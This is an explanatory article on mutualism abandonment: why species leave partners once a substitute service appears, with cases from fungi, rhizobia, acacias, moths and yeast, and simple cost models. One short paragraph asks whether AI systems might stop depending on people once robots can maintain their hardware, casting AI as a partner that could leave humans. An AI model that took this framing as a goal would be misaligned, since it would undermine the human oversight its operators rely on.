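# Mutualism abandonment: what happens when a partner's service becomes available elsewhere

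## Mutualism, services and dependence

Mutualism abandonment occurs when one species in a partnership gets what its partner provided from another source and lives on without that partner. Biologists do not yet know why this happens in some lineages and not in others. Chomicki, Kiers and Renner note in *The Evolution of Mutualistic Dependence* that some organisms come to depend heavily on a partner, while others stay independent or regain most of their independence after losing it. This section describes what partners exchange, the drawbacks of the exchange, and how researchers measure how much one species needs another.

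### What partners exchange

A mutualism is an interaction between two species that benefits both on balance. *Coevolutionary Dynamics and the Conservation of Mutualisms* (Bronstein, Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) compares it to a market in which each species trades something it can get easily for something it could get only with difficulty or not at all. A service is what one partner supplies to the other. The recipient either cannot perform the service itself or, according to *Ecology and evolution of insect–fungus mutualisms* (Biedermann and Vega, 2020), performs it less efficiently. Most services provide nutrition, protection or transport.

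Mutualism differs from symbiosis, which means only that two species live in close physical contact. A pathogen and its host live in symbiosis without mutual gain, while a bee and a flower are mutualists even though their contact lasts only a few seconds.

Two partnerships serve as running examples here. The first is between plants and arbuscular mycorrhizal (AM) fungi, soil fungi that live partly inside plant roots. About 70% of plant species form this partnership, which is over 400 million years old, according to Bisot, Oyarte Galvez and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth*. The fungus grows fine threads, called hyphae, into soil that the roots do not reach. The hyphae absorb phosphorus and other nutrients and carry them to the root. Inside the root's cells, the fungus forms small tree-shaped structures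 called arbuscules, which *An Updated Review on the Modulation of Carbon Partitioning and Allocation* identifies as the main site of exchange. The plant supplies the fungus with sugars and fats in return.

AM fungi can supply up to 80% of a plant's phosphorus, and plants give them on average 6% of the carbon they fix by photosynthesis. *Duration and intensity of shade differentially affects mycorrhizal growth- and phosphorus uptake* cites other estimates of this carbon share, with early figures of about 4%, later ones of 20–30% under some circumstances, and an average somewhat below 10%. The fungus needs carbon to build the network that finds the phosphorus. The carbon needed for a hypha rises with its volume, while the phosphorus it can absorb rises with its surface area. Bisot and colleagues estimated the flows of carbon and phosphorus from time-lapse images of growing networks. They found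 wide variation between samples and over time, but on average the phosphorus delivered to the plant was roughly proportional to the carbon the fungus received.

The second example is a flower and its pollinator. The flower produces nectar, a watery solution of sugars. An animal that drinks it brushes against the anthers, which hold the pollen, and carries some of it to the next flower of the same species. The plant gets transport for its pollen and the animal gets food.

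### What the exchange costs

The cost of a mutualism is whatever growth, survival or reproduction an organism gives up by taking part. Some services add no cost because they are by-products of something the supplier would do anyway. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* distinguishes these from direct investments, which an organism makes at its own expense. Nectar and the carbon that a plant sends to its fungus are both investments.

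Biologists have not settled how much of a burden nectar production is for plants. Pyke (1991), in *What does it cost a plant to produce floral nectar?*, stated that nectar may take up to 37% of a plant's available energy, and tested for a burden by removing nectar from Christmas bells, an Australian wildflower. The plants made more nectar to replace it and produced fewer seeds. Harder and Barrett, in *The energy cost of bee pollination for Pontederia cordata (Pontederiaceae)*, concluded instead that making nectar probably takes little energy for most bee-pollinated plants. Pyke and Ren's later review, *Floral nectar production*, found that biologists widely assume nectar production burdens plants, although the evidence is scant and hard to interpret.

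Besides taking energy to make, nectar attracts animals that harm the plant, and measuring the nectar's sugar would not capture that harm. *How scent and nectar influence floral antagonists and mutualists* showed the effect in a field experiment with a hawkmoth whose caterpillars eat the plant. Plants that could not make nectar received about 11% as many of the moth's eggs as ordinary plants did.

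Flight is a pollinator's main use of energy, so an insect saves energy by staying where it is, while a plant benefits when the insect moves on to another plant of the same species. *Nectary tracks as pollinator manipulators* reports that insects walked across an average of 4.1 petals per flower in *Swertia bimaculata*, a plant of the gentian family that spreads its nectar over all the petals of a flower. Such conflicts of interest are normal in a mutualism and do not by themselves end it.

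The words "on balance" matter in the definition because each partner must gain more than it loses, and both amounts change with the surroundings. The same two species can therefore be mutualists in one field and not in another. *AM-Induced Alteration in the Expression of Genes, Encoding Phosphorus Transporters* reports that spring wheat with AM fungi on its roots grew less than wheat without them, even in soil short of phosphorus, so the wheat lost more than it gained.

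### Facultative and obligate partners

A facultative mutualist can live and reproduce without its partner, whereas an obligate mutualist needs its partner to do so. Legumes are facultative partners of rhizobia, bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, and form the partnership only in certain environments. AM fungi are obligate partners of plants because they have no other source of carbon.

An obligate mutualist needs a partner but may accept many species in that role. Bronstein and colleagues report that in most mutualisms, each species can get its service from a wide range of others. Partners can also differ in how choosy they are. Many orchid species rely on a single species of orchid bee, while the bee visits many orchids and other plants.

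### Measuring dependence

Between the facultative partner that hardly notices a loss and the obligate one that dies of it lies a continuous range. Biologists place an organism on that range by its dependence: the share of its fitness that it loses when its partner is gone. Fitness means success in surviving and reproducing, and experimenters usually stand in for it with something that they can count or weigh, such as seeds, offspring or body mass. The calculation is:

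dependence = (fitness with partner − fitness without partner) ÷ fitness with partner × 100%

A result of 0% means the partner makes no difference, and 100% means the organism is obligate. A negative result, as with the spring wheat, means the organism did better alone.

The figures come from removal experiments. With flowers, the experimenter covers some with a bag or cage to keep insects out, leaves others open, and counts the seeds. In *Seed Production and Pollinator Dependence in Native Wildflowers*, open flower heads of Illinois bundleflower produced 57.9 seeds on average and bagged ones 8.55. Dependence is the share of seeds lost, here 49.35 seeds, or 85%. For purple coneflower the counts were 172 and 106, a dependence of 38%.

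A bag or cage that keeps pollinators out might itself reduce seed numbers, for instance by shading the plant, so careful experiments include a check for this. *Reproductive Ecology and Severe Pollen Limitation in the Polychromic Tundra Plant* reports such a check on *Parrya nudicaulis*, an Arctic wildflower. Caged plants produced 0.45 seeds each and open ones 2.37, which means the plants depended on pollinators for 81% of their seeds. Hand-pollinated plants set as many seeds inside a cage as outside it, which rules out the cage as the cause of the difference.

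Flowering plants as a group depend heavily on animal pollinators. In *Widespread vulnerability of flowering plant seed production to pollinator declines*, Rodger, Bennett and colleagues (2021) used a global dataset to show that pollinators are crucial for reproduction in half of wild flowering plants. According to the University of Konstanz, which took part in the work, the data cover well over 1,000 species. Without animal pollinators, it reports, a third of flowering plant species would produce no seed and about half would lose at least 80% of their fertility.

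With AM fungi, experimenters add the partner instead of removing it. They grow plants in soil without the fungus and add it to some of them. Adolfsson, Solymosi and colleagues (2015), in *Mycorrhiza Symbiosis Increases the Surface for Sunlight Capture in Medicago truncatula*, gave one group of plants the living fungus, a second a mock preparation, and a third phosphate fertiliser instead. With the fertiliser group, researchers can test whether the plant needs the fungus or only the phosphorus. An ordinary removal experiment cannot separate the two, because it measures the loss in only one set of surroundings, which may contain other sources of the service.

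### Which hosts depend most

Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, compiled 378 measurements from 84 studies in which researchers removed beneficial bacteria from a host and compared its fitness with and without them. The data covered 106 pairings between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, including insects, plants, fungi, molluscs and worms. For each pairing, the team calculated the percentage loss of fitness, then tested which factors were associated with a large loss, using statistical models that account for similarities between related species.

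How hosts acquire their bacteria mattered most. Hosts that inherit them from a parent lost 52% of their fitness on average, while hosts that pick them up from the surroundings or from unrelated individuals lost 21%. The type of service also mattered. Hosts lost 43% where the bacteria supplied nutrition and 28% where they supplied defence. Hosts with inherited, nutritional bacteria lost the most, at 61%. Fisher and colleagues suggest that inheritance matters because it ties the partners' reproduction together and keeps the same lineages in contact over generations. They suggest that the type of service matters because a host needs nutrients in every generation but needs defence only when enemies are present.

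Individual pairings vary widely around these averages. Each generation of the giant tubeworm *Riftia pachyptila* acquires its bacteria from the sea, yet the worm cannot live without them. Aphids reliably pass the defensive bacterium *Regiella insecticola* to their young, yet suffer no appreciable harm when an experimenter removes it. Among the 54 pairings for which a date was available, the age of the partnership did not predict dependence either.

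The result on inheritance is the firmer of the two, but it is less precise than the averages suggest. The model that accounted for the bacteria's family tree gave a gap of about 37 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the model) ran from slightly below zero to 68 points. When the team reclassified two bacteria that hosts may acquire by both routes, the interval narrowed to between 7 and 53 points, which excludes zero. The comparison of nutrition with defence is weaker because its plot shows only seven defensive pairings, and the measured value of a defender depends on how many enemies the experimenter includes. These results are all correlations, as Fisher and colleagues note, so they cannot establish that inheritance causes dependence.

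### Unequal dependence

Fisher and colleagues measured the host's loss, which can differ from the bacterium's. Suppose a plant makes 100 seeds with its fungus and 90 without it, while the fungus makes 1,000 spores with the plant and none without it. The plant's dependence is 10% and the fungus's is 100%, so the fungus would die out if the exchange stopped.

The numbers are invented, but in real AM partnerships the fungus is also often the more dependent partner, since it gets all its carbon from plants, while many plants can take up some phosphorus through their own roots. In other partnerships, the larger partner or the host may be the one that cannot leave, and dependence can vary even within one kind of partnership. In *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018) tested different pairings of *Paramecium bursaria*, a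 single-celled animal-like organism, with the *Chlorella* algae that live inside it. In some pairings both partners could grow alone, in some neither could, and in others only the host was dependent.

### How dependence arises

An organism usually becomes dependent by losing a function that its partner reliably supplies. For example, a bacterium that makes its own amino acid, one of the building blocks of protein, may come to live where a partner provides plenty of it. A mutation that stops the bacterium from making the amino acid would once have killed it, but now does no harm and may even save energy. The mutation can therefore spread through the population by chance or by natural selection, leaving the bacteria dependent on the partner's supply.

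A high score in a removal experiment therefore does not prove that the partnership ever made the organism better off. The experiment compares how the organism does with and without its partner after it has lost the function, but the ancestor that still had the function may have done just as well alone. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, make the related point that many pairings between organisms and the microbes living inside their cells look beneficial to both sides, with little direct evidence that they are.

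An auxotroph is a microbe that cannot make a nutrient it needs and must take it up from its surroundings. Researchers can create auxotrophs deliberately and use them to build a mutualism in the laboratory. *Disentangling strictly self-serving mutations from win-win mutations in a mutualistic microbial community* studies two yeast strains engineered in this way. The first strain needs lysine, an amino acid, and releases hypoxanthine, a compound related to one of the building blocks of DNA. The second needs hypoxanthine and releases lysine. Each overproduces what the other lacks, to its own detriment, and in a medium that contains neither nutrient they can only grow together. But an auxotroph can use the nutrient from any source, so if an experimenter adds lysine to the flask, the first strain can grow without the second.

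A similar question has come up about artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems now depend on people for services such as building and repairing hardware, but robots might provide these services later. Would AI systems then stop depending on people, and would the partnership end as well?

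## How leaving a partner differs from cheating it, replacing it or losing it

*Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (Sachs and Simms, 2006) describes three ways a mutualism can end. One or both partners may go extinct. One may become a parasite, which keeps taking what the other supplies but no longer gives a useful service in return. Or one may abandon the other and live independently. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (Kiers and colleagues, 2010) covers shifts to antagonism, switches to new partners, and abandonment. Antagonism is broader than parasitism and includes any relation in which one species gains at the other's expense. A switch to a new partner ends one mutualism but begins another, so the species is still a mutualist.

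### How to tell the endings apart

Most cases can be told apart by whether the two species are still in contact, whether the one that changed still takes the other's service, and whether the species that changed persists. Partner switching and abandonment are the same in all three respects, so telling them apart also requires knowing where that species now gets the service.

| Ending | Contact with the old partner | Still takes the old partner's service | Persists | Present source of the service |
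|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No | None |
| Parasitism | Yes | Yes, without a useful return | Yes | The old partner |
| Partner switching | No | No | Yes | Another mutualist |
| Abandonment | No | No | Yes | The organism's own body, the environment, or a species that is not a mutualist |

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Coexisting Species and the First Known Case of a Cheater*, found a parasitic species among the *Epicephala* moths of tropical Asia, which normally pollinate the plants their caterpillars eat. Of four *Epicephala* species on one kind of plant, one lacks the structure that carries pollen and does not pollinate. A family tree of 40 species from the wider moth family indicated that it descended from a pollinator. The moth still uses the plant, so its lineage stopped pollinating without leaving its partner.

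Partner switching can leave a host worse off. The stinkbug *Plautia stali* normally carries beneficial *Pantoea* bacteria. According to *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs*, strains of *E. coli* that evolved the ability to live in the insect outcompeted the native bacteria because they were better at colonising it, but they did much less for its reproduction.

A plant in rich soil may do without AM fungi for a season, and its offspring may take them up again in poorer soil. Evolutionary biologists therefore consider a partnership lost only when a lineage lives without the partner for many generations.

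Sachs and Simms used "abandonment" for any return to independent life. A narrower meaning is more useful for studying substitutes, in which the organism still obtains the service but not from a mutualist. This meaning excludes an organism that leaves its partner because it no longer needs the service at all.

### Why an organism leaves

How a partnership ended does not explain why it ended. An organism may leave because a substitute has appeared, because it no longer needs the service, or because the partner has become rare or now does it more harm than good. The change is a substitution only if the organism has a new source of the service.

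Reversing the change experimentally should give a different result for each cause. An organism that left for a substitute should do worse when the substitute is removed. One that no longer needs the service should do well without any source of it, until the need returns. If the partner had only become rare, the organism should benefit when the partner returns. If the partner had become too great a burden, the organism should do worse with it than without it, so its measured dependence would be negative. These tests work best soon after the change, before the organism has lost the traits that the partnership requires.

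Some ant-plants have lost their ants at high altitude, probably because ants are scarce there. A partner's scarcity can also lead to substitution. When pollinators become scarce, some plants evolve to fertilise themselves, replacing the pollinators' service with their own pollen transfer.

A laboratory mutualism between bacteria that fed each other amino acids may have broken down because relying on a partner had become a handicap, even though the partner's service was still valuable. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* reports that the breakdown followed exposure to stresses that threatened the survival of both partners. The researchers propose that a mutualism can hold back both partners' adaptation to stress, in which case becoming autonomous may be the most effective response.

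### Acacias that needed less defence

The best evidence on what happens when a partner's service is no longer needed comes from the whistling-thorn acacia of East Africa. The tree houses ants in hollow, swollen thorns and feeds them nectar from glands near its leaves, and the ants attack animals that browse on it. At a site in Kenya, fences had kept wild herbivores heavier than 15 kg out of six four-hectare plots since 1995, while six other plots stayed open to all wildlife. Palmer (2008), in *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores*, compared the two sets of plots after ten years.

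Trees inside the fences had fewer active nectar glands and fewer swollen thorns. The sampled trees were an estimated 47 to 70 years old, much older than the fences, so the reduction was almost certainly a response by individual trees and not an evolved change. Trees that housed the ant *Crematogaster nigriceps* hardly reduced their rewards. This ant prunes its host's buds, which may have the same effect on the tree as browsing.

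The cut in rewards changed which ants lived on the trees. *Crematogaster mimosae*, normally the most common species, defends its tree aggressively and raises its young in the swollen thorns. Inside the fences, the share of trees it occupied fell by more than 30%, and its average colony was 47% smaller. It responded 50% less aggressively than in the open plots when an experimenter disturbed its tree. It also tended scale insects, which suck the tree's sap, on 19.4% of branches, compared with 9.7% in the open plots. *Crematogaster sjostedti* doubled its share of trees and became the most common ant. It defends trees less strongly and depends little on their rewards, since it nests in holes that beetle larvae bore in the stems.

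These changes probably harm the trees. In eight years of records on more than 1,750 acacias, those with *C. sjostedti* grew more slowly than trees with the other ants and died at twice the rate. The records alone cannot show whether the ant weakens trees or settles on weak ones. However, Palmer and his colleagues also removed *C. sjostedti* from some trees, and after 18 months beetle attack on these trees was 77% lower than on trees that kept their colonies.

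The acacias stayed in contact with their ants but supplied fewer rewards, so the relation moved towards antagonism without being abandoned. The fences had removed the need for defence against large mammals, but the trees still benefited from protection against beetles, which *C. mimosae* also appears to provide. When a partner supplies several services, an organism that cuts back because one has lost its value can lose the others too.

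### Rhizobia that stopped forming nodules or stopped helping

Rhizobia live in nodules, small swellings on a legume's roots. There they fix nitrogen, converting the gas from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugars. Rhizobia can also live in soil without a plant, so a strain may stop cooperating either by staying out of the nodules or by living in them without fixing nitrogen.

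Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent mutualism breakdown events in a legume rhizobia metapopulation*, looked for both outcomes in *Acmispon strigosus*, a small wild legume. They tested 85 strains of *Bradyrhizobium*, a genus of rhizobia, from ten sites along a 700 km stretch of California. They applied each strain to seedlings of a single plant line, usually ten per strain. They called a strain effective if it consistently formed nodules, increased the plant's growth and supplied a measurable amount of nitrogen from the air.

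Seventy-three strains were effective. Six formed nodules but did not improve growth by fixing nitrogen. The other six formed no nodules, except for one strain that produced a single nodule on one plant. Helpful and unhelpful strains were scattered across the bacteria's family tree. The team inferred from this that the ability to form nodules on this plant had been lost five times, and effectiveness three or four times.

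Strains that no longer form nodules look like cases of abandonment because they live outside the plant and get their carbon from another source. But one of the six came from a nodule, and the team suggests that it entered with a strain that could form one. *Dynamic genomic architecture of mutualistic cooperation in a wild population of Mesorhizobium* raises the same possibility for another genus of rhizobia, in which strains without nodulation genes turned up inside nodules. If these strains feed there, they are parasites, although testing them one at a time would make them look independent. A strain that cannot form nodules on *A. strigosus* might also form them on another legume, which would be partner switching.

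The six strains that form nodules without helping fit the description of parasitism better, since they remain in contact with the plant and still take its sugars. They are not necessarily cheaters. The review *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) proposed a definition based on fitness, which one of its authors explained to MSUToday, Michigan State University's news site. Cheating must raise the cheater's fitness above the average for its own population and lower its partner's fitness below the average for the partner's population. A strain with a broken gene may fail to help a plant without gaining anything. The review found many reports of poor partners but very little fitness data showing that any met the definition.

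An earlier study of the same legume, *Interspecific conflict and the evolution of ineffective rhizobia* (Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues, 2019), supplied some of that missing data by testing 30 strains on several plant lines. On plants from their own site, strains that formed nodules increased plant mass an average of 7.5-fold over plants that received no bacteria. The one strain that counted as ineffective there increased it only 1.6-fold. Strains that provided negligible benefits did better than others inside the plant, and the less a strain helped, the more common it tended to be at its site, which suggests that natural selection favours the unhelpful strains. This evidence is indirect, because the team judged the bacteria's fitness from nodule mass and from how common each strain was, and plant growth in these conditions does not reliably predict how many seeds the plant will make.

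Neither study can show how common abandonment is among rhizobia, because the collecting methods favour bacteria that live with plants. The Molecular Ecologist's *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* points out that strains thriving in the wider soil might never turn up near the plant's roots. Even for the 15 soil strains in the 2020 study, the team exposed seedlings to soil and took bacteria from the nodules that formed, which excluded any strain unable to enter a nodule. Of the eight strains taken from root surfaces, four could not form nodules. The sample is too small to support an estimate, but it suggests that sampling outside nodules would find many more strains that have abandoned the partnership.

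### Plants that live off fungi or other plants

Some plants have stopped photosynthesising and take all their carbon from fungi. *Evolutionary histories and mycorrhizal associations of mycoheterotrophic plants dependent on saprotrophic fungi* reports about 580 such species and more than 40 independent origins. The fungus may have obtained the carbon from a photosynthesising plant nearby. With an AM fungus, the relationship is parasitism, because the plant is still in contact with the fungus and takes more than before without returning any carbon.

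Others draw on saprotrophic fungi, which feed on dead matter and do not depend on plants for carbon. If the ancestors of such a plant traded with AM fungi, the plant has abandoned its old partner and become a parasite of a different kind of fungus. The classification describes a relation between two species, so the same plant can be classified differently in different relations.

An organism can abandon one partner and remain just as dependent on another species. Mistletoe, a parasitic plant, takes water and minerals from the branch it grows on and has no use for fungi in the soil. Because its host is not a mutualist, the loss of the fungi counts as abandonment rather than replacement. But the mistletoe is not autonomous, since it cannot live without its host.

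### When a substitute makes a partner harmful

*Greya politella* is a small moth of western North America that lays its eggs in the flowers of woodland stars, a group of wild herbs. The female pollinates a flower as she pushes her abdomen into it to lay, and her caterpillars later eat some of the seeds. Whether the plant gains depends on which other insects visit. In studies from the early 1990s, Thompson and Pellmyr found that the moth's pollination benefits the plant little where other pollinators, such as bee flies, are common. Thompson and Cunningham reported in *Geographic structure and dynamics of coevolutionary selection* (2002) that the relationship is mutualistic in some places and antagonistic in others.

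Suppose a moth's visits add 30 seeds to a plant and its caterpillars eat 10, for a net gain of 20. If bee flies already fertilise nearly every seed, the moth may add only 2, while its caterpillars still eat 10. The plant now has a net loss of 8 seeds, although the moth behaves as it did before.

A plant that has another pollinator cannot easily keep the moth out of flowers that are open to other insects, so the moth goes on taking seeds, even though the usual account of substitution predicts that the plant will abandon it. A substitute leads to abandonment only if the organism that has it can also end contact with its original partner; otherwise, the substitute can turn that partner from a mutualist into a parasite.

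For clover, people supplied the substitute, nitrogen fertiliser. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) took soil from Michigan plots that had been fertilised for 33 years and from unfertilised plots beside them. They added small amounts of this soil to pots of young clover and gave the plants no nitrogen, so that growth depended on bacteria from the soil. Clover given bacteria from the fertilised plots produced 55% less biomass.

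Clover's main bacterial partner was about three times less abundant in the fertilised soil, and a set of genes associated with poor service was more than 28 times as common in the nodules of plants that received this soil. Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the loss to each change, but the evidence for the effect of the genetic change is weaker because the estimated effect was smaller and fell just short of conventional statistical significance (P = 0.069).

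In this case, the substitute came first, and the partner then became rarer and less useful. The study does not show how one led to the other. Plants with plenty of nitrogen may have become less strict with poor rhizobia, grasses may have crowded out the clover, or other soil bacteria may have displaced the clover's rhizobia. Whatever the mechanism, the causes of leaving can reinforce one another. A plant that returned to the partnership after the fertiliser stopped would find fewer good partners than before.

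### How often mutualisms break down

Sachs and Simms used family trees to trace what had happened to mutualists, and found that shifts to parasitism were relatively rare, while returns to autonomy had occurred in many kinds of organism. In these trees, a parasite among mutualist relatives indicates a shift to parasitism, and an independent species among them indicates abandonment. Early models had led biologists to expect mutualists to become parasites, since an organism that takes a service without giving anything in return should outcompete one that reciprocates. Sachs and Simms suggested that autonomy might be a common outcome of mutualism that researchers had overlooked.

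Sachs and two colleagues tested the idea on bacteria in *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* (2011). They used a family tree of 350 bacterial species to infer 72 changes in how bacteria live with hosts. Only two were exits from mutualism, one to parasitism and one to independent life. They concluded that bacterial mutualisms are stable and rarely end in abandonment or parasitism.

Comparing the two exits with all 72 changes makes exits look rarer than they are, because at least 42 of those changes were bacteria starting to live with a host for the first time. A lineage can leave a mutualism only after entering one, and the tree contains about 12 entries, nine by independent bacteria and three by parasites. Two exits from 12 entries is still low, but it isn't evidence that leaving almost never happens. The tree was also a sparse sample, limited to species with sequenced genomes,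 and would miss any lineage that left recently.

A closer look at 14 well-studied partnerships, however, showed that bacteria had abandoned their hosts in four and shifted to parasitism in none. The four involved rhizobia, glowing bacteria that live in squid, bacteria that protect ants' fungus gardens with antibiotics, and bacteria in the guts of stinkbugs. All four kinds could already live outside the host and spent extensive stages of life there. Bacteria that pass only from parent to offspring tend to lose the genes they would need elsewhere, and *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* describes this loss as often irreversible.

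The results from *Acmispon*, in which effectiveness had disappeared at least three times among only 85 strains, seem to contradict the finding that parasitism is rare, but the two kinds of evidence cover different spans of time. A mutant that takes without giving may arise often, spread for a while and die out, leaving no trace in a tree of distantly related species. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* describes a model of trade between plants and fungi that produced this pattern. Many of the simulated partnerships that ended in stable mutualism went through a period of parasitism first, and others went through one before going extinct. On 8% of the model's fitness landscapes, though, the partners settled into a lasting mixture of mutualism and parasitism.

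Frederickson (2017), in *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown*, argued against the assumption that partners are always close to exploiting each other. Her view of parasitism is close to that of Sachs and Simms. How often partners leave is still uncertain and seems to vary between groups. For example, plant lineages have repeatedly dropped AM fungi, while bacteria that live only inside their hosts may be unable to leave.

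Family trees of living species also have a bias that more sampling cannot remove, because species that died out after losing a partner are usually missing from them. Species that survived the loss appear as cases of abandonment. The trees can therefore show that leaving is possible, but not what share of the species that lost a partner survived.

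## When a substitute makes a partner not worth its cost

A partner's service can lose its value even if the partner doesn't change. Pollination by *Greya* moths, for example, loses its value where bee flies are common, because the flies pollinate the same plants. An outside supply of a nutrient has the same effect, because the first units usually help an organism more than later ones. Beyond some level of outside supply, the partner does the organism more harm than good.

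### The leaving threshold

The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real species. An organism needs a nutrient, and its benefit from a total supply z is:

f(z) = z/(z + 1)

One unit gives a benefit of 0.5, two units give 0.67, and the benefit approaches 1 as the supply grows. A partner supplies 1 unit and costs the organism 0.1, measured on the same scale as the benefit. Another a units come free from the surroundings. The partner's unit then adds:

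f(a + 1) − f(a) = 1/((a + 1)(a + 2))

The partner is worth keeping while the benefit it adds exceeds 0.1. That benefit is 0.5 with no free supply, 0.167 with one free unit and 0.083 with two. Leaving is better once the free supply, a, exceeds about 1.70, where (a + 1)(a + 2) equals 10.

When a is 1, the surroundings supply as much as the partner does, but the organism should still keep the partner because the second unit adds more benefit than the partner costs. If the partner cost only 0.05, it would be worth keeping until a reached 3. These results depend on each extra unit adding less benefit than the last. If every unit added the same benefit, the outside supply would not change the partner's value.

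Many organisms can scale an exchange down instead of ending it. If an organism can take any amount up to 1 unit from its partner, at a cost of 0.1 per unit, it should start cutting back when the amount available elsewhere, *a*, reaches 1.16 and stop trading only at 2.16. Legumes seem to adjust in this way. In *Legumes Modulate Allocation to Rhizobial Nitrogen Fixation*, Friel and Friesen (2019) grew *Medicago truncatula* with its rhizobia under different levels of nitrogen and light. Soil nitrogen substitutes for what the rhizobia supply, while light affects how easily the plant can spare carbon. The plants changed how much they put into roots and nodules as the return on each changed.

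### When the substitute has a cost too

Most substitutes have a cost of their own. A plant that takes up more phosphorus by itself, for example, may have to grow more roots. Suppose that in the invented example the substitute costs c per unit and the organism can take as much of it as it likes. The organism then does better to leave the partner only if c is below 0.1, the partner's cost per unit. If c is between 0.1 and 0.25, it should keep the partner and also use some of the substitute. Above 0.25, the substitute is not worth using while the partner remains.

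A substitute may also take resources to set up, such as those needed to grow a new organ. If the organism spends K once and then gets two units free, it gains 0.667 − K by leaving, compared with 0.4 by staying with the partner alone. Leaving is therefore better only if K is below 0.267. Once spent, K no longer affects the choice, so an organism may stay with a partner that it would leave if it already had the substitute.

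An organism that uses resources on a substitute gives up whatever else it could have made with them. *An Economic Framework of Microbial Trade* applies comparative advantage, an idea from economics, to microbes that exchange metabolic products. Two species can both gain from trade as long as they differ in how much of one product they give up to make another, even if one species makes everything more efficiently.

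Suppose one microbe can turn a unit of resources into either 4 units of amino acid A or 2 of amino acid B, while its partner can make only 1 of either. The first microbe is better at making both, but it gives up 2 units of A for each unit of B it makes, while the partner gives up only 1. If they trade 1.5 units of A for each unit of B, both gain. An organism that becomes able to perform its partner's service therefore does not necessarily gain by leaving.

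*C–N exchange model of legume–Rhizobium symbiosis incorporating ATP budget constraints* uses the same comparison. In the model, trade can benefit both sides only where the legume needs more carbon than the bacterium to get a unit of nitrogen. The bacterium switches from taking up nitrogen directly to fixing it when it enters the partnership, so it must also get at least as much nitrogen by fixing it as it would have by direct uptake. A change in the surroundings can thus end the gains from trade by making nitrogen easier for either partner to get.

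### Two yeast strains and a rising supply

Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature*, tested how a living mutualism changes as the environment supplies more of what the partners exchange. They used two engineered strains of budding yeast. The Trp− strain cannot make the amino acid tryptophan but overproduces another, leucine, and the Leu− strain does the reverse. The researchers substituted for both partners' services by adding the two amino acids to the medium, with eight times as much leucine as tryptophan, roughly their ratio inside cells.

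Each day the team grew the yeast for 23.5 hours, then diluted it tenfold into fresh medium with the same supplements, so a population had to double about 3.3 times a day to maintain its size. The team grew the strains both together and alone, and judged the effect of the partnership by how abundant each strain became. Growth rates would not have worked, because any population at a steady size doubles about 3.3 times a day, with or without a partner.

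Alone, the Trp− strain needed at least 2 micromolar (μM) tryptophan to survive, and the Leu− strain needed at least 32 μM leucine. With 1 μM tryptophan and 8 μM leucine, neither could survive alone, but the two persisted together. With 8 μM tryptophan and 64 μM leucine, each could survive alone but did better with the other. With 32 μM tryptophan and 256 μM leucine, the Leu− strain was about as abundant with its partner as without it, while the Trp− strain was less abundant with its partner than alone.

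The team then tested 16 levels of supply, from none to 200 μM tryptophan and 1,600 μM leucine, with six starting mixtures of the strains at each level. At the lowest levels, both strains died out. As the supply rose, the partnership became obligate for both strains, then obligate for one and facultative for the other, and then facultative for both. The relationship then became parasitic, with the Leu− strain gaining from the other's presence and the Trp− strain losing. At still higher levels, both did worse together than alone, and finally the Trp− strain displaced the Leu− strain. Some cultures had not settled after seven days, so the team estimated their final composition from the strains' relative growth rates.

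### How the model produces the sequence

Hoek and colleagues reproduced this order with two equations, in which X is the density of the Trp− strain and Y that of the Leu− strain:

dX/dt = rₓX · (Y + a)/(Y + a + κ) · (1 − X − Y) − δX

dY/dt = rᵧY · (βX + a)/(βX + a + κ) · (1 − X − Y) − δY

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a strain's density changes. On the right, the terms work as follows:

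- rₓX and rᵧY are the growth of each strain under ideal conditions. The growth rates rₓ and rᵧ are 1 and 0.925, because the Leu− strain was about 7.5% less fit when both amino acids were plentiful.
- The fraction is the effect of the amino acid that the strain cannot make. Its supply comes from the partner and from the supplement, a. The fraction has the same levelling-off shape as the benefit in the invented example, and κ, set at 0.12, is the supply at which growth reaches half its maximum.
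- β, set at 2, reflects the assumption that the Trp− strain gives its partner more than it receives.
- (1 − X − Y) is the room left for growth. Both strains use the same other resources, so each slows the other down as the culture becomes crowded.
- δX and δY are the losses from dilution. The model treats dilution as continuous, with δ set at 0.5.

The supply that a strain needs to live alone follows from these terms. For a small population of the Trp− strain without its partner, Y is 0 and the room left is close to 1, so the population grows only if:

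rₓ · a/(a + κ) > δ, or a > δκ/(rₓ − δ)

With the published values, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.12 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.120. For the slower Leu− strain, it is 0.5 × 0.12 ÷ (0.925 − 0.5) = 0.141. These are scaled quantities, not concentrations, but the Leu− strain also needed more of the supplement in the experiment. Solving the equations for the steady state of the mixed culture gives the other boundaries.

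| Outcome | Supply in the model (a) | Trp− strain | Leu− strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Below about 0.082 | Dies out | Dies out |
| Obligate mutualism | 0.082 to 0.120 | Needs its partner | Needs its partner |
| Obligate for one strain only | 0.120 to 0.141 | Can live alone, does better with its partner | Needs its partner |
| Facultative mutualism | 0.141 to about 0.17 | Does better with its partner | Does better with its partner |
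| Parasitism | About 0.17 to 0.22 | Does worse with its partner | Does better with its partner |
| Competition | About 0.22 to 0.73 | Does worse with its partner | Does worse with its partner |
| Exclusion | Above about 0.73 | Survives alone | Dies out |

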